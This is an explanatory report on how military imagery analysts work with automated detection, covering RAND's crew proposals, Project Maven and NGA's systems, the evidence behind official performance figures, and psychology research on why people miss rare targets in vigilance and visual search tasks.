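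False alarms were an even bigger obstacle. An article in the Lincoln Laboratory Journal describes a radar system whose first stage needed a low threshold to catch most of the targets, which let in a high density of false alarms that later stages had to reduce. By 2005, Dougherty reports, the best-tested programs could find 90 percent of targets in fine-grained radar images, with about one false alarm per square kilometre. At 4,000 square kilometres an hour, a rate the panel used in its own examples, that means more than one false alarm a second. When the programs had to find only half the targets, the rate fell to one per 50 square kilometres. On the coarser images that Global Hawk would take when covering ground at full speed, false alarms were up to 100 times too frequent for the software to be used for screening.

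The programs were also poor at telling military vehicles from others. When set to find 90 percent of targets, they mislabelled half of the non-target objects they examined as targets, including 90 percent of those that were the size of a target. They would have been of very little help to an analyst studying images of a city full of lorries. Dougherty adds that analysts resisted the software partly because its displays were crude and often replaced one kind of confusion with another. The panel still thought the software could help by cueing people, though it expected this to make analysts more productive without reducing their workload.

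In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, a companion to the 2012 RAND report, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) were similarly cautious about software for video. They recommended using it to direct analysts to significant frames, and concentrating on particular targets and environments. They also wanted standard tests on footage for which the right answers were known.

### Reorganising the crews by area

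The Air Force assigned a fixed crew to each aircraft, however busy or quiet its feed was. RAND's 2012 report suggested assigning crews to areas instead, a change that did not depend on better software. One crew would handle all the urgent work in Baghdad, for example, whichever drone the video came from. A pool of other analysts at the same station would do the slower work and lend people to the crew when it got busy. The crew's supervisor would choose which feeds to watch live and which to record for later, when analysts could fast-forward through most of them. RAND called this "PED triage".

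To show how it might work, RAND made up a scenario set on one day near Baghdad, loosely modelled on operations in 2006, with two Reapers, one carrying Gorgon Stare. The crew starts with five people, two of them supervisors. By noon it has ten, because teams are clearing two roads of bombs and each needs a watcher and a communicator. At 4:30 p.m. a ground unit reports mortar fire. The supervisor has two analysts search the recent wide-area footage for the flash of the launcher, and they find it. Four more people join to support the patrols that set off towards the spot, bringing the crew to 14.

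Under the old rule, two ordinary cameras and ten wide-area views would need 42 people on duty, even with the smaller crews. The new arrangement needs fewer people only if the supervisor can safely leave most of those views unwatched. It also assumes that the ground station receives the full wide-area image, which was not yet feasible, and that the extra analysts are already at work in the pool. RAND recommended trying the arrangement in an exercise first.

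Even so, the proposal directly addressed two of the problems. Triage gave the Air Force a way to decide what to leave unwatched, and the mortar search shows the value of going back through recorded video. The proposal did less for the analyst who still had to watch a quiet compound live. RAND hoped that software would eventually take over some of that watching, and designed the area crews with this in mind.

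### The founding of Project Maven

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted the new team to "reduce the human factors burden of FMV [full-motion video] analysis", produce more intelligence that commanders could act on, and improve military decisions. Its first task was to automate processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED), or assist the people doing it, for video from tactical drones and medium-altitude aircraft in the campaign against Islamic State.

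Work told the team to organise the labelling of training data, obtain or develop algorithms, and secure the computing power to run them. The team would then build the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, and more advanced ones would follow. Work asked for monthly updates, starting within five days.

These tasks suited the unwatched feeds and empty scenes quite well. A detector could run on a tactical drone's video when no analyst was free, or scan an empty scene until Shanahan's white pickup appeared. The memo's first tasks did not include searching old footage.

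Colonel Drew Cukor, who headed the team, described its work at a conference that summer. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team was focusing first on 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. Analysts and engineers were already cleaning up the footage, and a commercial firm was to help label it. Adams reports that the first algorithms reached users in December.

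Shanahan said the aim was to move analysts from staring at video to thinking about what it meant, and that nobody planned to get rid of them. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Even a threefold gain would have lowered RAND's figure of 117,000 analysts only to 39,000, about seven times the entire staff of the Air Force's ground stations.

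## How do machine detections reach analysts today?

Project Maven has grown into two systems with similar names. NGA Maven is a set of detectors that find objects in satellite images and drone video. Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, is the software in which many soldiers and analysts see those detections. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) describes it as a package that brings many kinds of intelligence together on one screen. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. A user can select a detected vehicle, compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

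NGA's own analysts also have ASPEN, a five-year project to modernise how they produce intelligence, which began in May 2023. Rob Shields, its manager, told SpaceNews in 2024 that it covers "all the workflow from detection through reporting". He said Maven mainly supports fast and accurate targeting, while ASPEN is meant to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. A launcher on a road is a possible target for a Maven user, while for an ASPEN user it may be the first sign that a base has departed from its usual routine. Much of ASPEN is ordinary software, and Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, called it "only partially based on AI" in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*.

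NGA builds the detectors and has managed Maven's imagery work since January 2023. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licences for the Smart System, where many people judge the detections. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that office to take over the Smart System completely.

### From the satellite to the report

Staff at NGA's headquarters first help decide which satellites should photograph which places. *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), a written statement by NGA's deputy director, describes them sitting beside Space Force personnel and weighing competing requests. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in spring 2025 that a typical object they hope to find fills about 0.02 percent of the field of view, whereas a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture at an automated passport check. In an image 10,000 pixels on each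 side, 0.02 percent is a patch about 140 pixels on each side.

A detection model then processes the image. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), a speech published by NGA, Whitworth said the agency was getting millions of detections a day and using AI to help sift them. Reviewing even one million a day, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 350 people a full eight-hour shift, so analysts probably never look at most of the detections.

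Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection*, part of the company's general documentation for defence software, lists what a stored detection can contain: its outline, class, the model that produced it, the sensor type, and a confidence label of high, medium or low. Each detection links to only one image. If scores of 0.72 and 0.78 both counted as medium, an analyst could not tell them apart from the label. Maven's own set-up may differ.

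The same documentation shows how software can request only certain detections, such as high-confidence launchers in one district. The software can also subscribe to that selection, so that new matches arrive automatically and detections that no longer qualify disappear. A filter that is too narrow can hide a real launcher from the user, as can an alert threshold that is too high.

In Maven Smart System, the detections that remain appear as yellow boxes on satellite images or drone video. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting, adds that the map outlines friendly forces and no-strike areas in blue. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system, found that it also picks out images for analysts to review. The system then passes the work from analysts to the officers who choose targets,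 then to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage.

It is less clear whether analysts still search the rest of each image. In a podcast on Audioboom, Whitworth described an algorithm that goes through the imagery "on your behalf" and then flags something for a person to look at. That description could fit either cueing, where analysts also search the rest of the image, or filtering, where they look only at what the algorithm flags.

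Analysts can now also get information about detections from large language models. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, said these models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. In March 2026 Palantir described loading another company's detections into Maven Smart System, where users could ask an AI assistant about them in plain language. An analyst who reads only the assistant's answer does not see the boxes or the imagery.

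CSIS writes that analysts are still responsible for validating the software's labels and that the system makes this quick and easy. Analysts are not supposed to rely on the label alone, and Whitworth told Defense One that they always look for corroboration before they brief a commander or the president on a possible threat.

### How corrections return to the model builders

For years Maven relied on contractors to label the images that its detectors learn from, and NGA officials described labelling as key to the programme, according to Breaking Defense (2024). In 2024 NGA was planning to spend more than $700 million on labelling. ASPEN's managers want government analysts to produce labels during their normal work. NGA also plans to convert analysts' structured observations, the standardised records they keep of what they saw and where, into training labels.

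Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed a detector getting worse as the weather changed. They reported this directly to the developers, who improved the detector's performance across different conditions. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles and tested the changes in a military exercise at the end of each. For units in the field, NGA has a system called GAMBLER, which Whitworth says can train a specialised model in hours or days instead of months.

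If analysts look only where the detector has drawn a box, these corrections will give the model builders examples of objects wrongly marked as launchers, but none of launchers the detector missed. Retraining on such data year after year could reduce false alarms without improving recall.

### Products without an analyst

Some intelligence now leaves NGA without an analyst having worked on it. In June 2025 Whitworth said the agency had begun to put a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around these products. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the border includes a matrix showing whether a machine examined the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the matrix for each product. NGA declined to release the template.

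The distinction in the matrix matters because automating the distribution of an analyst's finding mainly affects delivery, while automating the examination of the image can send a false alarm to a commander as intelligence. Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defense secretary and the president assess the product and ask more questions. It also leaves them with some of the checking an analyst would otherwise have done.

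Whitworth was less clear about who answers for a mistake. In the podcast he said that "the buck stops with us" for training the machine properly, which makes NGA responsible as an institution. An ordinary report has an analyst who can explain the judgement, while a fully automatic product may have only the model's developers, the officials who approved its use and the reader. Whitworth said a human may have to double-check a model's output in targeting, warning and navigation safety, but a product checked this way is no longer fully automatic.

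NGA also accredits models. In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, Whitworth describes accreditation as an evaluation of how soundly a programme develops and tests its models. NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, and a year later it was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process. Accreditation can keep badly tested detectors out of use, but it doesn't measure how often analysts who use an accredited detector reach the right answer.

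### What the official figures count

Officials have given many figures for the effect of these systems, but none with a method that would let an outsider check it. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports one of the figures most relevant to analysts, that they had sorted through 40 percent more sensor imagery in the past year with the help of computer vision. The figure is undated, but Whitworth was speaking as NGA director, so it predates November 2025, when Bredenkamp took over, according to NGA's *Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp*.

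| Claim | Speaker and date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent more imagery in a year | Whitworth, before November 2025 (Defense Daily) | Imagery that analysts "sorted through", in unstated units |
| Hours cut to minutes | Whitworth, May 2025 | Time from sensing to engagement for one targeting cell in one exercise |
| Latency down 80 percent in a year | Whitworth, May 2025 | Delay in running the models |
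| Detection time down by as much as 80 percent | Markham, March 2026 | "Some cases" that military commands reported to NGA |
| About 30 percent of basic analytic work | Markham, March 2026 | Work done by change detection and similar tools, with no definition of "basic" |
| 20,000 active users, later over 30,000 | Whitworth, May 2025; Markham, March 2026 | People using NGA Maven, with no measure of how much |

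The 40 percent gain would be impressive if analysts examined the extra imagery as carefully as before. NGA expects its volume of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026). Tripling in six years is growth of about 20 percent a year, so a few more gains of 40 percent would put analysts comfortably ahead. But analysts can also get through more images by looking only at the boxes around machine detections, in which case they may search less ground even though they open more images.

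The two 80 percent figures measure different things. Whitworth's is for the time a model takes to process an image and produce detections. Defense One describes the same improvement as a shorter time between an object's appearance and its detection, which could also include delays in getting the image to the model. Markham's is for finding an object of interest, and it is the best case, not an average. Neither figure measures whether the detections were right. NGA's web page lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance as one of Maven's successes, but it doesn't give the test, the objects or the error rates.

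The user counts may not refer to the same software. Whitworth said NGA Maven had 20,000 users, while Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* gives about the same number for Maven Smart System. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users in 2026 by starting from 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. At that rate there would have been about 63,000 users by March 2026, twice as many as Markham reported. Either Markham's count and the 20,000 figure cover different systems, or growth was much slower than Palantir claimed.

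In the best-known claim, Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System with a targeting cell of about 20 people, could match a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Whitworth repeated this a year later, credited NGA Maven as well, and said that the small team could "match and even exceed" the old one. By 2026, Palantir's Chad Wahlquist was speaking of 2,000 intelligence officers reduced to 20, in an interview quoted in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Probasco's comparison cannot show how many imagery analysts a detector replaces, because it was between whole targeting cells, one of which was working in an exercise.

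Much of the time saved may come from bringing data together rather than from machine detection. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting data together and only 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, this means that putting all the data on one screen could make them up to 33 times faster, even with no machine detections. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The drop from hours to minutes in Whitworth's exercise covers this whole process, up to the engagement of the target. A year later, in SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, Markham said NGA was still "looking to" achieve the reduction from hours to minutes in certain analysts' workflows.

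### Pierson's case for machine-first detection

Shelby Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, gives a very different impression of the daily work. In *Sensing the Threat*, published in August 2026, Pierson writes that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely heavily on manual exploitation, with analysts scanning images, identifying objects and assessing change by hand. The paper gives no percentage, and its information stops at 7 January 2026. But Pierson has managed this work, and the account is compatible with Markham's testimony, because people would still do 70 percent of the basic work if software does 30 percent.

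Pierson wants to reverse the arrangement so that software makes the first pass over all imagery, and analysts scan by hand only when a case demands it and they can justify doing so. Pierson reasons that machines are faster and more consistent at triage, and that analysts should spend their time on what people do best, such as judging an adversary's intentions. The volume of imagery supports this. CSIS quotes an estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If that means calendar years, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day.

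The paper attributes the delay more to institutions than to technology. Secrecy rules keep developers from the images they need to retrain their models. Procurement officials approve a fixed version of the software, which then goes out of date. Successful trials end because no office or budget exists to continue them. Analysts build their careers on personal judgement, so a machine that detects objects before they do threatens their standing. They are also personally accountable for their conclusions and have little official guidance on how to use a confidence score in a report, so it is sensible for them to check everything by hand. Pierson proposes written rules for validation and audit, continual retraining, and a single official with the power to end trials that lead nowhere.

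Pierson's paper is advocacy. It recommends buying commercial imagery first, and its illustrations come from Vantor, a company that sells such imagery. Its evidence that rivals are ahead is also weak. Pierson describes Chinese software that combines satellite images with coastal sensors and ships' radio signals to flag unusual loitering or construction in the South China Sea, but the sources are think-tank and press reports, and the paper has no figures for how often the software is right. In Israel, according to Pierson, automated detection is a first pass that alerts analysts to movement or change at known sites. But one of the main sentences about Israeli practice cites NGA's page on its own AI, which doesn't mention Israel.

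Evidence from Ukraine and NATO shows that such software is spreading, but not whether it works well. In Federal News Network's October 2026 industry interview, *Behind effective drone warfare, a living globe of geospatial data*, Will Cocos said that the targeting cycle had become much faster both in Ukraine and in American units, but he gave no figures. NATO members took part in one of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023. According to Sandboxx News, the alliance was using Maven across its operational command by January 2026. This evidence doesn't show whether Ukrainian or NATO analysts examine whole images or only the places that software has flagged.

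### Reasons for caution

A machine-first rule would help most with imagery that nobody examines now. If no analyst will ever open an archive, running a detector that finds 60 percent of launchers is clearly better than leaving it unsearched, provided that people don't treat a lack of detections as proof that an area is empty. The rule is riskier where analysts already search carefully, because the filter would replace a search that works.

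It also works better for known objects than for unexpected ones. Whitworth told Defense One that Maven must be trained to find specific things, and that detecting anomalies, such as a truck where nobody expected one, is the programme's next stage. In 1962 analysts noticed the unfamiliar site at Banes because they were looking at the photographs themselves. Under Pierson's rule, someone would have had to justify that search in advance, which is difficult when nobody has thought of the thing to be found. NGA says that newer generative models will help discover new types of objects. If they do, this objection will weaken, but analysts would still need to know what those models miss.

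Targeting is harder still because, as Pierson points out, an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Armies modify and disguise their equipment, so detailed labels go out of date quickly. Pierson treats this as a reason to retrain models continually. It is equally a reason to keep people searching by hand until the new labels have been tested, especially since an enemy who learns what a detector misses can exploit it repeatedly.

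Pierson cites radiology as a model, because software there can review images first while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. But misses are harder to count in imagery analysis. A cancer that a screening programme misses often shows up later, when the patient falls ill, whereas a hidden launcher may move away without anyone learning that it was in the picture.

NGA could measure how often the software misses launchers by having analysts search a random sample of the images it had cleared. If one cleared image in 10,000 contained a missed launcher, analysts would have to search about 30,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. They could reduce the work by concentrating on places where launchers are likely, but the sample would be less representative. Slipping images of known launchers into the stream would also take less work, but it would test only whether the software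 flags launchers that NGA already knows how to recognise.

Bredenkamp's promise so far is less sweeping than Pierson's rule. The director said in May that NGA was finalising a plan to become an "AI first organization", with people in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). In a machine-first workflow, though, the software has already selected the images a person will see. Pierson and a more cautious analyst would disagree mainly about whether that selection is one of the decisions that matter most.

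## Why do trained people miss rare targets?

Pierson would let software search first partly because it is more consistent than people. Psychologists have measured two separate effects that reduce human detection. In the vigilance decrement, people detect a smaller share of targets the longer they watch. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working. A video analyst watching a quiet compound faces both, because a truck may cross the picture once in a shift and be gone in seconds. An analyst of still images faces mainly the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, and medical screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on.

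### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch for submarines. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, built a test around a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead. Participants had to press a key after each double jump. Each session lasted two hours without a break.

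In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps and look for double jumps, which occurred only once in 150 steps. They missed about 16 percent in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second, and 27 and 28 percent in the last two, so nearly all the decline in detection came within the first hour.

One explanation is underload, in which the task is too dull to hold attention and people start thinking about something else. When experimenters interrupt a dull task to ask people what they are thinking about, people report more unrelated thoughts as the session goes on. Underload is also consistent with Mackworth's finding that people improved for a while when a telephone message halfway through the watch asked them to do better. The message should not have helped if they had run out of capacity.

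*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding, and their performance falls more steeply when events come faster or when they must compare each event with something held in memory. Ultrasound shows that blood flow to the brain declines along with performance, but not in people who look at the same display without having to detect anything.

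The two accounts conflict on whether extra tasks would help an analyst watching a quiet video feed, since they would help a bored analyst and hurt a depleted one. Rest should help both. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept performing as well as they had in their first half-hour.

### Rare targets in pictures that stay on the screen

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people also miss rare targets when they can look as long as they like. Their volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

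The best-supported explanation is that people raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they demand before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, did not change reliably. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

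Some of this caution is sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct answers at prevalence p is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'.

The cautious analyst in the earlier example had a d' of 1.85. When half the scenes contain a launcher, the best criterion for an observer with that d' is zero, and the observer finds 82 percent of the launchers. When only one scene in 100 contains one, the best criterion is about 2.5 and the observer finds only 6 percent, because a lower criterion would add more false alarms than hits. That criterion is a poor choice for finding missiles because it treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If missing a launcher is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best criterion at 1 percent prevalence is zero again.

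People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that as prevalence falls, searchers look directly at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. This is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion using counts of hits and false alarms, because someone who inspects fewer objects will find fewer targets but also have fewer chances to mistake something else for one.

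A third cause is that people who have pressed "no target" hundreds of times can press it again by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults search for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer with an extra key.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
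|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns are for the group with the extra key, whose members had evidently noticed many of the tools just too late. Their misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent as tools became rarer, so Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that prevalence makes no difference when people can correct themselves. The group was also small, with only ten members who each saw 20 tools in the rarest condition. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later experiments in which corrections helped only marginally when the search was hard.

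People may miss rare targets because their minds wander, as may also happen during the boring clock test. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 1,420 letter searches each, with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses target prevalence added little to the prediction of accuracy once the statistical model included mind wandering. The researchers conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rarity probably also has a direct effect.

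There is good reason for that caution, because rarity was clearly linked to more mind wandering only in searches that contained a target. The difference was unclear in searches without one, which made up 90 percent of the low-prevalence condition. Some people may have said they were concentrating because they had just found something. Mind wandering also made people slightly slower to declare a picture empty, whereas rarity usually makes them faster, so mind wandering cannot easily explain why people stop searching early.

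### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

The most useful test on professionals comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared how radiologists read the same cancers in two settings. In the first, the radiologists believed they were doing normal clinical work, and about 1 percent of cases had cancer. In the second, they knew they were in an experiment, and half the cases had cancer. They missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the experiment, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but lower motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since the radiologists presumably cared more about patients they believed were real.

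An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The two results are compatible, because Gur's team measured how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases across all possible criteria. If a reader's criterion rose, they would miss more cancers but score no worse on that measure. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion moved.

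How often people learn whether they were right seems to matter more than expertise. In the same meta-analysis, feedback after every picture increased the shift by about one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues also describe a study of road hazards in moving scenes where the effect appeared only with feedback. Imagery analysts seldom find out whether a scene that looked empty really was, so many laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. But the effect can occur without feedback, as it did in the experiments by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues.

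Motor slips probably matter much less in professional work. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An analyst writing up a still image has even more time to notice a mistake.

The rarity of each type of target matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players inspected luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players may have known the rarest items less well, and the same would be true of an analyst who sees lorries every day but a particular launcher once in five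 years.

None of these experiments used imagery analysts, who know more about a scene than a student searching random letters. An analyst who has seen last month's image can judge a launcher likely in one place and very unlikely in another, so the analyst's criterion should vary from place to place. The results give reason to expect analysts to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, but they don't show how much larger.

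### Three kinds of miss

A person can miss a launcher by never looking at it, by looking at it without recognising it, or by noticing it and deciding it is something else. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody called these search, recognition and decision errors in a 1978 study of radiologists looking for lung nodules. About 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent recognition errors and 45 percent decision errors, although the study was small. The interpreters at Medmenham who saw the flying-bomb ramp and attributed it to dredging made a decision error.

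An eye tracker can distinguish search, recognition and decision errors fairly well. A camera records where the eyes point, up to 1,000 times a second, and software divides the record into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and the quick jumps between them. If no fixation falls near a missed target, researchers count a search error. Brief fixation there indicates a recognition error, and longer fixation, often totaling about a second or more, indicates a decision error.

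The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, because people can see things without looking straight at them. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, point out that a fixation two degrees from a bold letter may be close enough to identify it, but not if the letter is faint. A long fixation also does not prove that someone considered the target, because they may have been thinking about something else.

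In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letter-like shapes for either of two targets, each present 10 percent of the time. Without help, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. In more than half of those misses, they never looked at the target. Before correctly reporting that a display had no target, they had looked directly at only about 16 of the 24 shapes.

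### Why one find can hide another

Radiologists have known for decades that finding one abnormality makes a second easier to miss. They called this satisfaction of search, on the theory that the reader is satisfied with the first find and stops looking. Stopping early explains some of these misses, but eye-tracking studies found that readers often keep searching and still miss the second abnormality. The first find may take up attention or memory they need for the rest of the search. It may also lead them to look for more abnormalities of the same kind.

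This could be why interpreters overlooked the warhead base in the photograph of patrol boats at Mariel, although they also expected such a base to have fences and guards, which may explain the miss equally well. However, *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which finding one target did not make people worse at finding another. People missed targets more often when the targets were defined only by a broad category, which suggests that an analyst told to look for "anything unusual" has a harder job than one looking for a known launcher.

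### Remedies that mostly fail

Simple warnings do little to prevent misses. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that targets would be rare, asked them to resist answering "absent" automatically, and offered them a break every 200 pictures. Volunteers who could not correct their answers still missed 31 percent of the rarest tools.

Guiding people's eyes over the whole picture has also failed. Becker and colleagues cite two studies that used eye tracking to show searchers which areas they had not yet examined. The searches became no more thorough, and the low-prevalence effect was just as large. Showing half the objects at a time did not reduce the effect, and forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues had earlier tried a window that moved over the display in a spiral, which did not improve performance either.

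Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the object that most resembled the target, even if they thought no target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. It came back when other researchers then asked whether the chosen object really was a target, which any analyst would have to decide.

Short bursts of frequent targets work better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one improved detection. They interrupted the search with short runs in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms, as would be expected if people needed less evidence to report a target.

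Becker and colleagues repeated the test with 102 students, using either a burst of 50 searches, half with targets, or 50 searches with targets scattered through the session. Both methods raised detection of rare targets in the ordinary searches. In the eye-tracking experiment, scattered targets raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 percent, mainly by reducing search errors. The students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the target they had been seeing often, but did not examine more shapes.

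That makes the method useful for known targets but much less useful for unexpected ones. In another of the experiments, students looked for two targets but practised on only one, and their detection of the other did not improve. Practising on images of one launcher might not help an analyst find a different one. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to better discrimination because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms were already so rare, at about 1 percent, that a slightly lower criterion would have been hard to detect.

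In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested software that advised people when to stop searching simulated aerial video. Eighteen people looked for a person on the ground and judged whether that person was carrying a weapon. The software tracked their gaze and estimated when further searching would add almost nothing, based on time spent, number of eye movements and areas covered. At that point, a sign changed from a red "Explore" to a green "Move On". If someone asked to leave too early, the software briefly highlighted cluttered areas they had not examined.

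With the advice, average search time fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds per clip, though the paper's statistical test gives a saving of only 0.31 seconds. Neither hits nor false alarms changed significantly. The number of clips completed in 20 minutes rose only from 54 to 58, because searching was a small part of the roughly 22 seconds each clip took. Half the clips contained a person, so the experiment did not test rare targets. The software's estimate of the value of further searching would have to change if only one clip in 1,000 contained anyone.

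### Boxes around every candidate

Li and colleagues' 2025 study tested a cue that looks much like a detector's output. Students searched 24 letters on a mottled grey background for a T among Ls, and half the displays contained a T. In some displays, a yellow box surrounded every letter. The boxes showed where to look but not which letter was the target, and only one box in 48 held a T.

Each student saw every display twice during the session. In the first experiment, with 20 students, each display appeared once with boxes and once without. In the second experiment, half the displays had boxes on the second showing and the rest never had them. That experiment also began with 20 students, but Li and colleagues excluded two for poor performance.

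In both experiments the boxes reduced misses of the faintest targets, which differed from the background by 15 steps on a 256-step grey scale, but did not reliably help with bolder ones. Eye tracking showed that without boxes, students who missed a faint T had usually not looked close to it. With boxes, they looked much closer, and most of the remaining misses of faint targets were recognition errors. Students also spent less time on each fixation, perhaps because the boxes marked exactly where to look, but most of the improvement came from looking in the right places.

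The repeated displays helped to show whether people miss the same targets every time. Suppose someone misses 20 percent of targets on each viewing. If the misses are random, the person will miss only 4 percent of targets on both viewings, compared with 20 percent if the person always misses the same ones. Li and colleagues found both kinds of miss, and in the second experiment most of the misses that the boxes prevented were repeatable. An analyst's second look at an unmarked image would catch many random misses, but not a faint launcher that the analyst overlooks every time.

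The boxes slowed the search, at least when they were uncommon. In the first experiment, where half the displays had boxes, they did not slow it significantly. In the second, where a quarter did, students took longer to find the bolder targets, probably because the boxes drew their attention to faint Ls that they would otherwise have skipped.

The participants were students searching for letters that were present half the time, so the experiments did not test whether boxes reduce the low-prevalence effect. The boxes also marked every target, whereas real detectors sometimes miss one.

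## How does a box on the image change what an analyst sees and decides?

A detector boxes only some of the objects in an image, and some of its boxes are wrong. An analyst may therefore wrongly accept an object because it has a box, or neglect an area because it has none. Researchers have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly with soldiers, students and volunteers, though one small experiment used serving imagery analysts.

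### Radar analysts and three levels of reliability

In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter, Marciano and colleagues reported a test of 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force. They planted 10 to 18 objects in each radar image, a mix of targets and distractors, and arranged the targets as armies commonly deploy them. The analysts clicked on every object they took for a target. In half the blocks of 12 images, red rectangles surrounded some of the objects, and the experimenters told the analysts in advance whether 80, 50 or 33 percent of the rectangles were right. They paired each of these blocks with a similar one that had no rectangles.

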